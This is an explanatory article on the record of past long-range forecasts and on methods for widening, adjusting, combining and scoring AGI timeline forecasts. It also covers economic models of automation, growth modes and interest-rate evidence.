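| Jorgenson and colleagues, productivity (2004) | 10 years | Little | Growth of 2.6% a year | Too fast | Extended a boom |
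| AI test results (2022) | Up to 3 years | Scores rose | How fast | Too slow | Underestimated language models |
| Driverless taxis (2016 to 2019) | 1 to 5 years | They were feasible | Date and number | Too early | Driving needs very high reliability |

The last column is the least reliable, because naming a cause after the event is easier than showing it was the right one. For example, economists have at least five competing explanations for Keynes's error about working hours.

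### Leisure per week and over a lifetime

Forecasters have clearly overestimated how much the working week would shrink. Keynes made this error in 1930, and Kahn, Wiener, Dower and Gabor made it in the 1960s. But their forecasts all covered the same few rich countries over overlapping decades, so they provide at most two independent cases.

The claim that lifetime leisure grew as much as expected rests mainly on one study of British men. In it, Crafts found that paid work fell from 38.5% of a 20-year-old's expected waking hours in 1931 to 22.8% in 2011. Averaged over every remaining week of life, including retirement, this is a fall from 43 hours a week to 26. Because he started at age 20, he left out most of the extra time people now spend in education. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, gives that extra education as another reason lifetime hours fell more than weekly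 hours. *The Figure*, from the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse, puts the lifetime average at about 20 hours a week for a 20-year-old student today, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930.

Crafts's result also depends on counting housework as free time and, to a large extent, on people living longer. If AI brings more leisure, it may come more through longer education and retirement than through shorter working weeks, but the British figures don't show that higher productivity alone would increase leisure.

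### Total demand and demand for one input

Keynes thought people would soon have most of what they needed, Hansen feared that businesses would run out of reasons to invest, and Heilbroner expected demand to reach a ceiling. All three underestimated how much more people would want. Hansen is a weak example because he was describing what would happen without high government spending, so the two good cases are Keynes in 1930 and Heilbroner in 1966.

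Jevons's coal table was instead too high because it projected demand for a single input. Fogel's forecast of Chinese car sales was also too high, even though China's economy grew faster than he expected. Total demand can keep growing while demand for a particular product levels off or collapses, as demand for British coal did.

New wants have kept people employed because satisfying them took human labour. If machines could do that work, people could go on wanting more goods and services without needing more workers. Keynes's mistake about demand is therefore good evidence that people will find ways to spend the income AGI creates, but not that they will spend it on human labour.

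### Timing

Long-range forecasters have shown no consistent tendency to be early or late. Mullins found errors in both directions, though his averages leave out predicted events that haven't happened yet. Recent forecasts of AI test results have underestimated the pace of progress. The four results in the 2022 tournament amount to one surprise, and later forecasts of AI's programming ability add little independent evidence because they concern the same technology a few years later. Turing's and Simon's forecasts were decades too early, and forecasts of driverless taxis and laundry-folding robots have also been too early so far.

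Since about 2020, forecasts have erred in different directions for different tasks, so a forecaster can't apply the error in test-score forecasts directly to an AGI date.

### Fame and hindsight

These forecasts aren't a random sample, because people have forgotten many duller ones from the same years. Mullins's collection is less affected, because Muehlhauser chose the documents for the effort that went into them.

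Collections of old forecasts also miss events that nobody forecast. In the discussion below *Futurism's Track Record*, one commenter says that failing to predict home computers and the web was worse than predicting too much. Another replies that Murray Leinster described networked home computers in a 1946 story. A third points out that pulp magazines printed so many stories that one could find a match for almost any invention. Leinster looks like a forecaster in hindsight because we know which story to look for.

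Correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters are careful and 20 are reckless, and that one in twenty of the careful ones and half of the reckless ones predict a boom. If the boom happens, 4 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones were right, so a forecaster picked at random from those 14 is probably reckless. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this result from a formal model and found support for it in two laboratory experiments and in data on professional forecasts. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the reason, which is that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. Someone who became famous for predicting the AI boom may be an excellent forecaster, but we can only tell from the rest of their record.

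### Work when machines can do the new tasks too

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson pictures work as a landscape partly under water. Machines do the tasks below the surface, people do those on higher ground, and the water rises as machines improve. When factories began mass-producing cars, saddle makers earned less, but machinists and car designers earned more because their work had become more valuable. Such gains have usually outweighed the losses, but Hanson warns that this "need not continue". If machines came close to human ability at most tasks at once, a small further improvement would flood a wide plateau of tasks that people still do.

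*The Triple Revolution* was wrong about mass unemployment because displaced workers could move to work that machines couldn't yet do. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen if no such work were left. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, assumes that a finite amount of computing power, or compute, can do any kind of work, with robots where necessary, and that compute keeps growing without limit.

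He then separates bottleneck work, which the economy can't keep growing without, from supplementary work, which it can. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. His main results are:

- AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.
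- Output grows as fast as compute, or faster if AI also does research.
- Workers earn no more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them.
- Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The last result doesn't require wages to fall. If an economy has 1,000 units of compute and workers who can do as much work as another 1,000 units, labour earns half of all income. If compute then grows to 99,000 units, labour earns 1%, even if each worker's pay is unchanged.

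Income from compute could take a long time to match income from labour. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, based on an estimate from early 2023, and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a worker takes as much compute as a brain, replacing 4 billion workers would take between 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^27 operations a second. Computing capacity would have to double 15 to 22 times from its 2023 level before that happened.

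Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land, energy or other scarce resources. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that he compares full automation with no automation at all. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so they could still lose from further automation.

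Wages might also give little warning before they fall. In Restrepo's model, if progress in AI methods determines how fast work is automated, people with a particular skill can move to their remaining tasks and may earn more for a while, but their pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last one. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can fall sharply even while some tasks still need people, because automation displaces enough workers that labor is no longer scarce. High employment today is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after AGI.

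### Comparative advantage

A machine better than people at everything would not necessarily take every job. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines a medical appointment worth $1,000 if AI provides it and $200 if a human doctor does. If the same compute could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would forgo $1,000 of value, so the human doctor would keep the job.

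But as AI did more engineering, additional engineering would become less valuable. Once it was worth less than $1,000, moving some compute to medicine would be profitable. Restrepo makes this argument for all bottleneck work, because an economy can't grow indefinitely by expanding only some of its essential tasks. A doctor a fifth as productive as the AI would then earn a fifth of the cost of the AI's compute. If that cost fell to $100 an appointment, the doctor would earn $20 for each one.

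Smith replies that a richer society would always find more valuable uses for AI, so the value of AI's time would keep rising. In Restrepo's model, that value settles at a fixed level, which limits wages. They disagree about how quickly people run out of very valuable uses for more compute, and past technologies offer little evidence on that.

Smith says that well-paid jobs are possible, not guaranteed. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners found better uses for the land and labour that horses required. AI owners could similarly outbid other people for energy. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't even ensure enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

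### Demand for human service

People may also want a person to provide some services. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects richer consumers to spend more on "relational" work such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. He cites research that attributes more than 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes. In one of his own experiments, making an art print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a human had made it but by only 21% if AI had.

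That experiment shows that bidders cared who made an art print, but people may care much less who does their accounts. Historically, people bought more services as they got richer, but no machine could provide most of them, so we can't tell how many customers specifically wanted a human.

Even a mild preference for human work could matter a great deal if people tired of everything else. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services:

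satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. If L stays at 1, labour earns 9% of income when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Labour's share rises because additional machine-made goods become almost worthless while human services stay scarce.

Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share will probably approach zero. Land, historical artefacts and other goods will also stay scarce, and people may never have enough of some things that machines provide, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up the customer's time. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and would even if both were free. Wages in the American arts, entertainment and recreation sector total less than 0.6% of GDP, so the sector would have to grow enormously to replace the income people now get from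 other work.

Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, for example by giving each patient a tireless team of AI therapists. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, since people watch it to see human effort. Both could be right, because sport employs far fewer people than health care.

### Scarce compute and the law

People would keep their jobs longer if compute stayed expensive. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at some visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. However, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Slow progress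 in chips would therefore delay the replacement of workers, but probably not prevent it.

A physical task that machines could never do would protect labour more permanently. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that, in a standard model of production, labour keeps a fixed share of income if one essential task always needs people. If that task had a weight of 10% in production, workers would receive 10% of all income however much compute grew. Restrepo, however, assumes that machines can eventually do every task, and nobody has identified a physical task that machines certainly could never do.

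Governments could also protect jobs by requiring a human doctor or judge, or by limiting the land and energy available to data centres. Smith favours some limit on data centres, which would keep compute scarce. Unlike horses, people can vote for such laws, but the laws would reduce output, and companies might build data centres abroad. Taxes and labour law may already have helped working hours diverge between Europe and the United States, so forecasts of work after AGI depend on politics as well as technology.

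### Which reference class fits AGI?

Forecasters who accept the same history can still reach very different conclusions about AGI, depending on which past cases they think it resembles.

| Reference class | Examples | What it suggests for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Chatbots | Many users within months, with little effect on total output |
| General-purpose technology | Electricity, computers | Faster productivity growth after a delay of years or decades |
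| Change of growth mode | Farming, industry | Economic growth many times faster than before |

Hanson developed the idea of growth modes. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. His IEEE Spectrum article gives these round figures:

| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Doublings |
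|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. If a new mode of growth brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's estimate of a week to a month fits an earlier model in which industry's doubling time was 6.3 years. He argues that only an innovation affecting most of the economy could cause such a speedup. Computers did not, but machines that replaced human labour might, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries.

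Hanson's dates for the next change between economic modes assume that it will resemble earlier ones in the number of doublings in each mode, the sharpness of the change and the increase in speed, as he explains in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. But only two earlier changes are available for comparison, and the evidence for both depends on rough estimates of ancient populations. In 2000, his preferred model gave 1976 and 1996 as sample dates for the next change, both already past. His later abstract says that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He also complained on his blog that a magazine had made his article bolder than his draft, which said such a change "may" come.

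*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a model of continuous acceleration to similar data. In the model's simplest form, the growth rate is s × Y^B, where Y is world output and s is a constant. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46% faster, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If the first doubling takes 20 years, output becomes infinite after about 63 years. When the model includes random shocks, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

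Output can't become infinite, so Roodman treats his model's prediction that it will as a sign that growth may be less stable than it looks. A forecast based on the same kind of equation has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of population data and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Estimates for 2026 put the population at about 8.3 billion, growing by less than 1% a year. The fall in birth rates could not have been predicted from their curve, just as Roodman's can't show whether AI will restart the acceleration.

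Forecasters can draw on many examples of new software, but only a few well-documented general-purpose technologies and just two changes of growth mode since humans lived by hunting. The categories with more examples resemble AGI less, because electricity and computers left people with most of the work. They are a good guide to AI that assists workers but a poor one to AI that could replace nearly all of them. AGI that could do only cognitive work would fall between these two cases, and its effect on growth would depend on how quickly robots could take over the physical work.

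## How to adjust and hedge an AGI forecast

Forecasters who can't decide which reference class fits AGI can still use the track record to adjust their forecasts, and can choose plans that don't depend on a single date. The five steps below use the example of a forecaster who, in December 2026, expects AGI in about five years.

### Step 1: Fix the definition and the conditions

A forecaster should choose one definition of AGI and give separate dates for capability, diffusion and economic effect. In the example, unreleased systems count towards the capability date, and the date for economic effect is when AGI has clearly raised growth in US output per person.

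The forecast also needs to state its conditions. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within five years if governments don't slow its development and a 10% chance if they do. If a slowdown is 20% likely, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. The rest of the example assumes no slowdown.

### Step 2: Widen the interval

In the largest scored collection of long-range forecasts, 35% came true within 30% of their horizon. We can turn that figure into a forecast interval using the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait. A ratio of 2 means the event took twice as long as predicted.

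Assume that these ratios have a median of 1 and follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal bell curve. An event is then as likely to take more than twice the predicted time as less than half of it. The standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, must give a 35% chance of a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3:

1. The logarithms of 0.7 and 1.3 are −0.357 and 0.262.
2. If σ is 0.68, these are 0.52 standard deviations below the middle and 0.39 above it. A normal curve has 35% of its area between those points.
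3. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, so it runs from e^(−1.28 × 0.68) to e^(1.28 × 0.68), or from 0.42 to 2.4 times the median wait.

A five-year median therefore becomes an 80% interval of about 2 to 12 years.

One weakness of this calculation is that Mullins counted events that hadn't happened as failures, although some of those forecasts were never really about dates. Of the 236 forecasts whose events did happen, 152 (64%) succeeded. Fitting the same curve to that figure gives a σ of about 0.33 and much narrower intervals. The true spread could be closer to either value, but 0.33 is too low for a technology nobody has yet built, because it leaves out every forecast of something that hadn't happened.

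| Median wait | 80% interval, all forecasts | 80% interval, only events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 to 7 years | 2 to 5 years |
| 5 years | 2 to 12 years | 3 to 8 years |
| 10 years | 4 to 24 years | 7 to 15 years |
| 24 years | 10 to 57 years | 16 to 37 years |

The 35% figure also includes forecasts of quantities such as population, and forecasts scored against their own range of dates. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, so applying the ratio to a wait of three or five years is an extrapolation. AI may be more or less predictable than the subjects of the 1960s and 1970s forecasts.

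The curve probably understates the chance of a very long wait. With a five-year median, it gives only a 1% chance that AGI takes more than 25 years. Some forecasters already publish wider ranges. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He also reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Neither needs to widen his interval. Widening matters more for people who name a single year or a narrow range, such as Hassabis, who said two to three years. A median of two and a half years would become a range of roughly one to six years.

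Frequent revisions are another sign that an interval is too narrow. Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. A forecaster whose median can move by more than a year in three months shouldn't publish an interval of only a year either side of it.

### Step 3: Decide whether to shift the median

The record gives no general reason to move an AGI date earlier or later. Among the forecasts Mullins studied that came true, events predicted by experts happened on average about six years sooner than predicted, while events predicted from quantitative trends happened about half a year later. But only 19 of the experts' predicted events had happened, and a few of the things they predicted seemed to exist already when they made the forecast, so it would be a mistake to subtract six years from every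 expert's date.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's test results, which is a reason to move some dates earlier, but a forecaster's own record is a better guide to how far. Suppose our forecaster expected a series of AI milestones to take 12 months each and they took nine. If the remaining milestones also took three quarters of the expected time, AGI would be 3.75 years away instead of five. A short record deserves only partial weight, so the forecaster might make half the correction, which gives about 4.4 years. The change of about seven months is small compared with an interval ten years wide.

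The same method can move a date later. The AI Futures Project found that AI was progressing more slowly than in its *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a milestone that the scenario put 24 months away would take 32 months.

Obstacles that a model leaves out are another reason to choose a later date. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but Eli Lifland, who worked on the project, published a date of 2030 to allow for its unknown mistakes. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. His colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the newer model's probabilities for similar reasons.

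The running example keeps a median of five years.

### Step 4: Add the time AGI takes to affect output

To forecast an economic effect, the forecaster has to add a lag to the capability date. The lag is very uncertain. Electricity took about 40 years to raise American manufacturing productivity, but newer technologies have spread faster, and AGI could itself help firms adopt it. The table gives three possible lags, each as uncertain as the capability date.

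| Median lag | 80% interval for the lag | Median wait for the effect | 80% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 to 5 years | 8 years | 4 to 15 years |
| 5 years | 2 to 12 years | 11 years | 6 to 21 years |
| 15 years | 6 to 36 years | 21 years | 11 to 43 years |

A spreadsheet can produce these figures by drawing several thousand random waits for AGI and as many random lags, adding them in pairs and sorting the totals. Adding the medians gives a rough answer, but in the second row it gives 10 years instead of 11, because long delays raise the total by more than short ones lower it. Adding the ends of the two intervals gives 4 to 24 years, which is too wide, since a very early AGI and a very short lag rarely occur together by chance.

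AGI's arrival date and the lag before its use might not be independent, though. A shortage of chips or electricity could delay both, which would make the interval wider than the table shows. But a later AGI could have a shorter lag if companies had already done most of their reorganising around weaker AI.

With a 15-year lag, someone who expects AGI in 2031 would expect its economic effects in about 2048.

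### Step 5: Combine several forecasts

A single model's interval doesn't include the chance that the whole model is wrong. One remedy is to give several models explicit weights and average their probabilities for each date. Suppose our forecaster takes three views seriously:

- An extrapolation of recent AI progress, with a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.68.
- A survey of experts, with a median of 20 years and the same σ.
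- The view that AGI awaits a new idea, which has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year.

| | Weight | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 50% | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| Expert survey | 30% | 2% | 15% | 63% |
| New idea | 20% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| Combined | | 28% | 51% | 76% |

The combined median is about 10 years, and the 80% interval runs from a little under 3 years to 50. Averaging the three medians with the same weights would give about 15 years, because the third view's very long wait counts for more when averaging dates than when averaging probabilities. The combined forecast is already wide, so the forecaster shouldn't apply Step 2 to it again.

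Moving 20 points of weight from the extrapolation to the survey would lower the estimated chance of AGI within 10 years from 51% to 37%. There is no long record from which to calculate the right weights, so the best a forecaster can do is publish the chosen weights and explain them. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives most weight to its estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is clearer what speedup would correspond to automated programming than what revenue or task length would. Models that share the same data or judgements should also share one weight, or the forecaster will count the same evidence twice.

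Ord suggests a simpler version, combining the published forecasts of a few informed people who disagree. He compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their ranges overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

### Plans for early and late arrival

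A forecast this wide can still help someone choose a plan, even though it doesn't identify a single date to plan for. Some plans are worth most if AGI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives investing in the leading AI companies as an example, because with more time other companies may overtake them or their valuations may crash. Outreach to high-school students is worth more if AGI comes late.

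The table compares three ways an organisation might spend the same money on AI safety. The values are invented, and the probabilities come from the combined forecast above.

| Plan | Value if AGI comes within 5 years (28%) | Value if it comes later (72%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: improve security at AI companies now | 10 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Late: train new researchers | 1 | 8 | 6.0 |
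| Either: build a team that tests new models | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |

Training researchers has the highest expected value, even though it achieves little if AGI comes early. It remains the best choice if the chance of AGI within five years is below 37.5%. Between 37.5% and 43%, the testing team is best, and above 43% the security work is. An organisation with these values therefore needs to know only whether the chance of early AGI is above or below about 40%, not a precise date.

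The values matter as much as the probabilities. If better security could prevent a catastrophe when AGI comes early, its value in that case might be 20 instead of 10. Its expected value would then be 7.0, the highest of the three, even though early AGI would be no more likely. This is the main argument for hedging against early arrival, when people will be least prepared. Ord thinks governments and academics should hedge much more against it, but that people who already work on AI risk may be hedging too much.

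Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have any influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation leaves out an advantage of early safety work, which is that fewer people are doing it now than probably will be later. Ord guesses that when someone's best plan takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for both the chance that AI arrives first and the advantage of working early.

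The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists choosing the plan that minimises regret as a common mistake. In the table, the testing team minimises the worst regret because it is never more than 4 points behind the best plan. But choosing it for that reason ignores the probabilities and gives up 0.7 points of expected value. A large organisation or a whole field can also divide its money among plans, which makes sense if each of the first few security specialists or researchers achieves more than the hundredth.

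### Option value and triggers

Paying to keep a choice open can be worthwhile. Suppose a government could spend 10 units on a programme that would be worth 16 if AGI came soon and nothing if it didn't. If the two cases are equally likely, committing now has an expected value of 0.5 × 16 − 10 = −2, so the government should not commit now.

But suppose it could spend 1 unit on preparation and decide in two years, when it will know whether AGI is close. The delay reduces the programme's value from 16 to 14. The expected value is then 0.5 × (14 − 10) − 1, or +1. Preparing first is worth 3 units more than committing at once because it leaves the option to stop if AGI isn't close. A related argument applies to adopting AI. Acemoglu and Lensman found that if people can't reverse the adoption of a technology that might cause a disaster, they should adopt it gradually and learn as they go.

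This argument works only if the warning comes early enough to use. If the government had only a 50% chance of recognising in time that AGI was close, the preparation would just break even. If the warning always came too late, the preparation would be wasted. Ord doubts that the uncertainty about AGI will resolve before the events arrive, so he warns against simply waiting. Preparation differs from waiting because it shortens the time needed to act.

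A trigger is a commitment to act when AI reaches an observable level of capability. It should come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a security measure takes 12 months to put in place, and the government wants it ready before AI can complete tasks that take an expert 160 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, it will double twice during those 12 months, so the trigger should be 160 / 4, or 40 hours. If it doubles every four months, the trigger should be 20 hours. A government that isn't sure of the rate should use the lower figure.

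Triggers have two practical problems. The first is choosing what to measure. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear what task length would correspond to fully automated programming, so a government shouldn't rely on task length alone. The second is that companies use models before releasing them. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release, so a trigger based on public tests would have fired at least six weeks late. Companies would have to report internal results for the trigger to work on time.

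### Interest rates as evidence about timelines

Forecasters can use interest rates to check an AGI forecast against the beliefs of people with money at stake. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be very high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates.

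The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / s

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future just because it is later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and s is how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and s is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

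Chow and colleagues support this claim with data on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth over the following decade or two. The data cover only a few decades and contain no episode of explosive growth.

In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either AGI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made the same argument when the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. Real rates have since risen a good deal. In August 2026, the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Lange (2026) reported in *10-Year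 TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* that the 10-year real yield was about 2.95% in early December.

But these rates can't show whether investors give AGI a small chance or none. Suppose consumption will either grow by 2% a year for 30 years, or by 2% a year for 20 years and then 30% a year for ten. Under the Ramsey rule above, a dollar due in 30 years is worth 41 cents today (e^(−0.9)) without the boom and 2.5 cents (e^(−3.7)) with it. If the boom has a 10% chance, the dollar is worth 0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × 2.5, or about 37 cents.

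| Chance of the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The bond is worth most in the futures without a boom, so those futures largely determine its price. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only about 0.3 percentage points to its yield. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the American 10-year real yield rose by about that much between 6 and 16 November 2026, from 2.63% to 2.92%. If ρ were 0.7% instead of 1%, a 10% chance of a boom would be consistent with a rate of 3.0%. Present rates are therefore evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within 20 years, but not that they think it impossible.

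Other events also move real rates. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows large jumps after the American tariff announcements and the start of the war between the United States and Iran, and TipsWatch attributes most of the rise in 2026 to inflation. Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) finds that the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around major AI announcements, so AI news doesn't explain the rise.

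In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 releases of leading AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found a similar pattern. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their AGI dates earlier. The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if good news about AI makes people expect faster growth.

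Several explanations are possible:

- AI could make future incomes less certain, so people save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in a simple model.
- The gains could go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to be no richer.
- Faster growth could make government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion.
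- New and better goods could make money more useful in the future, which would encourage saving. The economics writer Nicholas Decker raises this objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), and Chow and colleagues accept that it could break the link between growth and interest rates.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) also predicts higher interest rates. It assumes that people who are wealthy when transformative AI arrives will control more of it. Competition to build up wealth beforehand would then raise one-year rates to 10 to 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Rates haven't risen nearly that much, which is evidence against investors expecting such a race soon.

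Interest rates deserve a small weight in an AGI forecast because economists disagree even about whether expecting AGI would raise or lower them. Rates are also evidence only about AI's expected effects on consumption and survival. If investors expected AGI in 2030 but thought it would take 20 years to raise incomes, 10-year bond yields would hardly reflect it.

### Stating a forecast so that it can be scored

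Checking old forecasts was hard partly because of how forecasters had worded them. Mullins's team needed a moderate amount of interpretation or more for 41% of the forecasts it checked. Some used terms that later became obsolete, such as gross national product, or named countries that no longer exist. An AGI forecaster can avoid most of these problems by following a few rules:

- Define the event, and say who will judge whether it has happened if people disagree.
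- Say whether the forecast is for when something first happens or for what will be true in a particular year.
- Give probabilities for several dates, including the chance that it never happens. Ord observes that most people treat a single named year as the date when they can start complaining.
- State any conditions, and what happens to the forecast if they fail.
- Include milestones within the next year or two, so that others can check part of the forecast soon.
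- Record a simple baseline to compare with the forecast later.
- Keep the old versions and date every revision.

The combined forecast in Step 5 would then be a 28% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, 51% by the end of 2036 and 76% by the end of 2051. If AGI arrived in 2034, the three squared errors would be 0.28², 0.49² and 0.24², for an average Brier score of 0.13. Someone certain of AGI by 2030 would score 0.33, and someone certain that it wouldn't come before 2060 would score 0.67.
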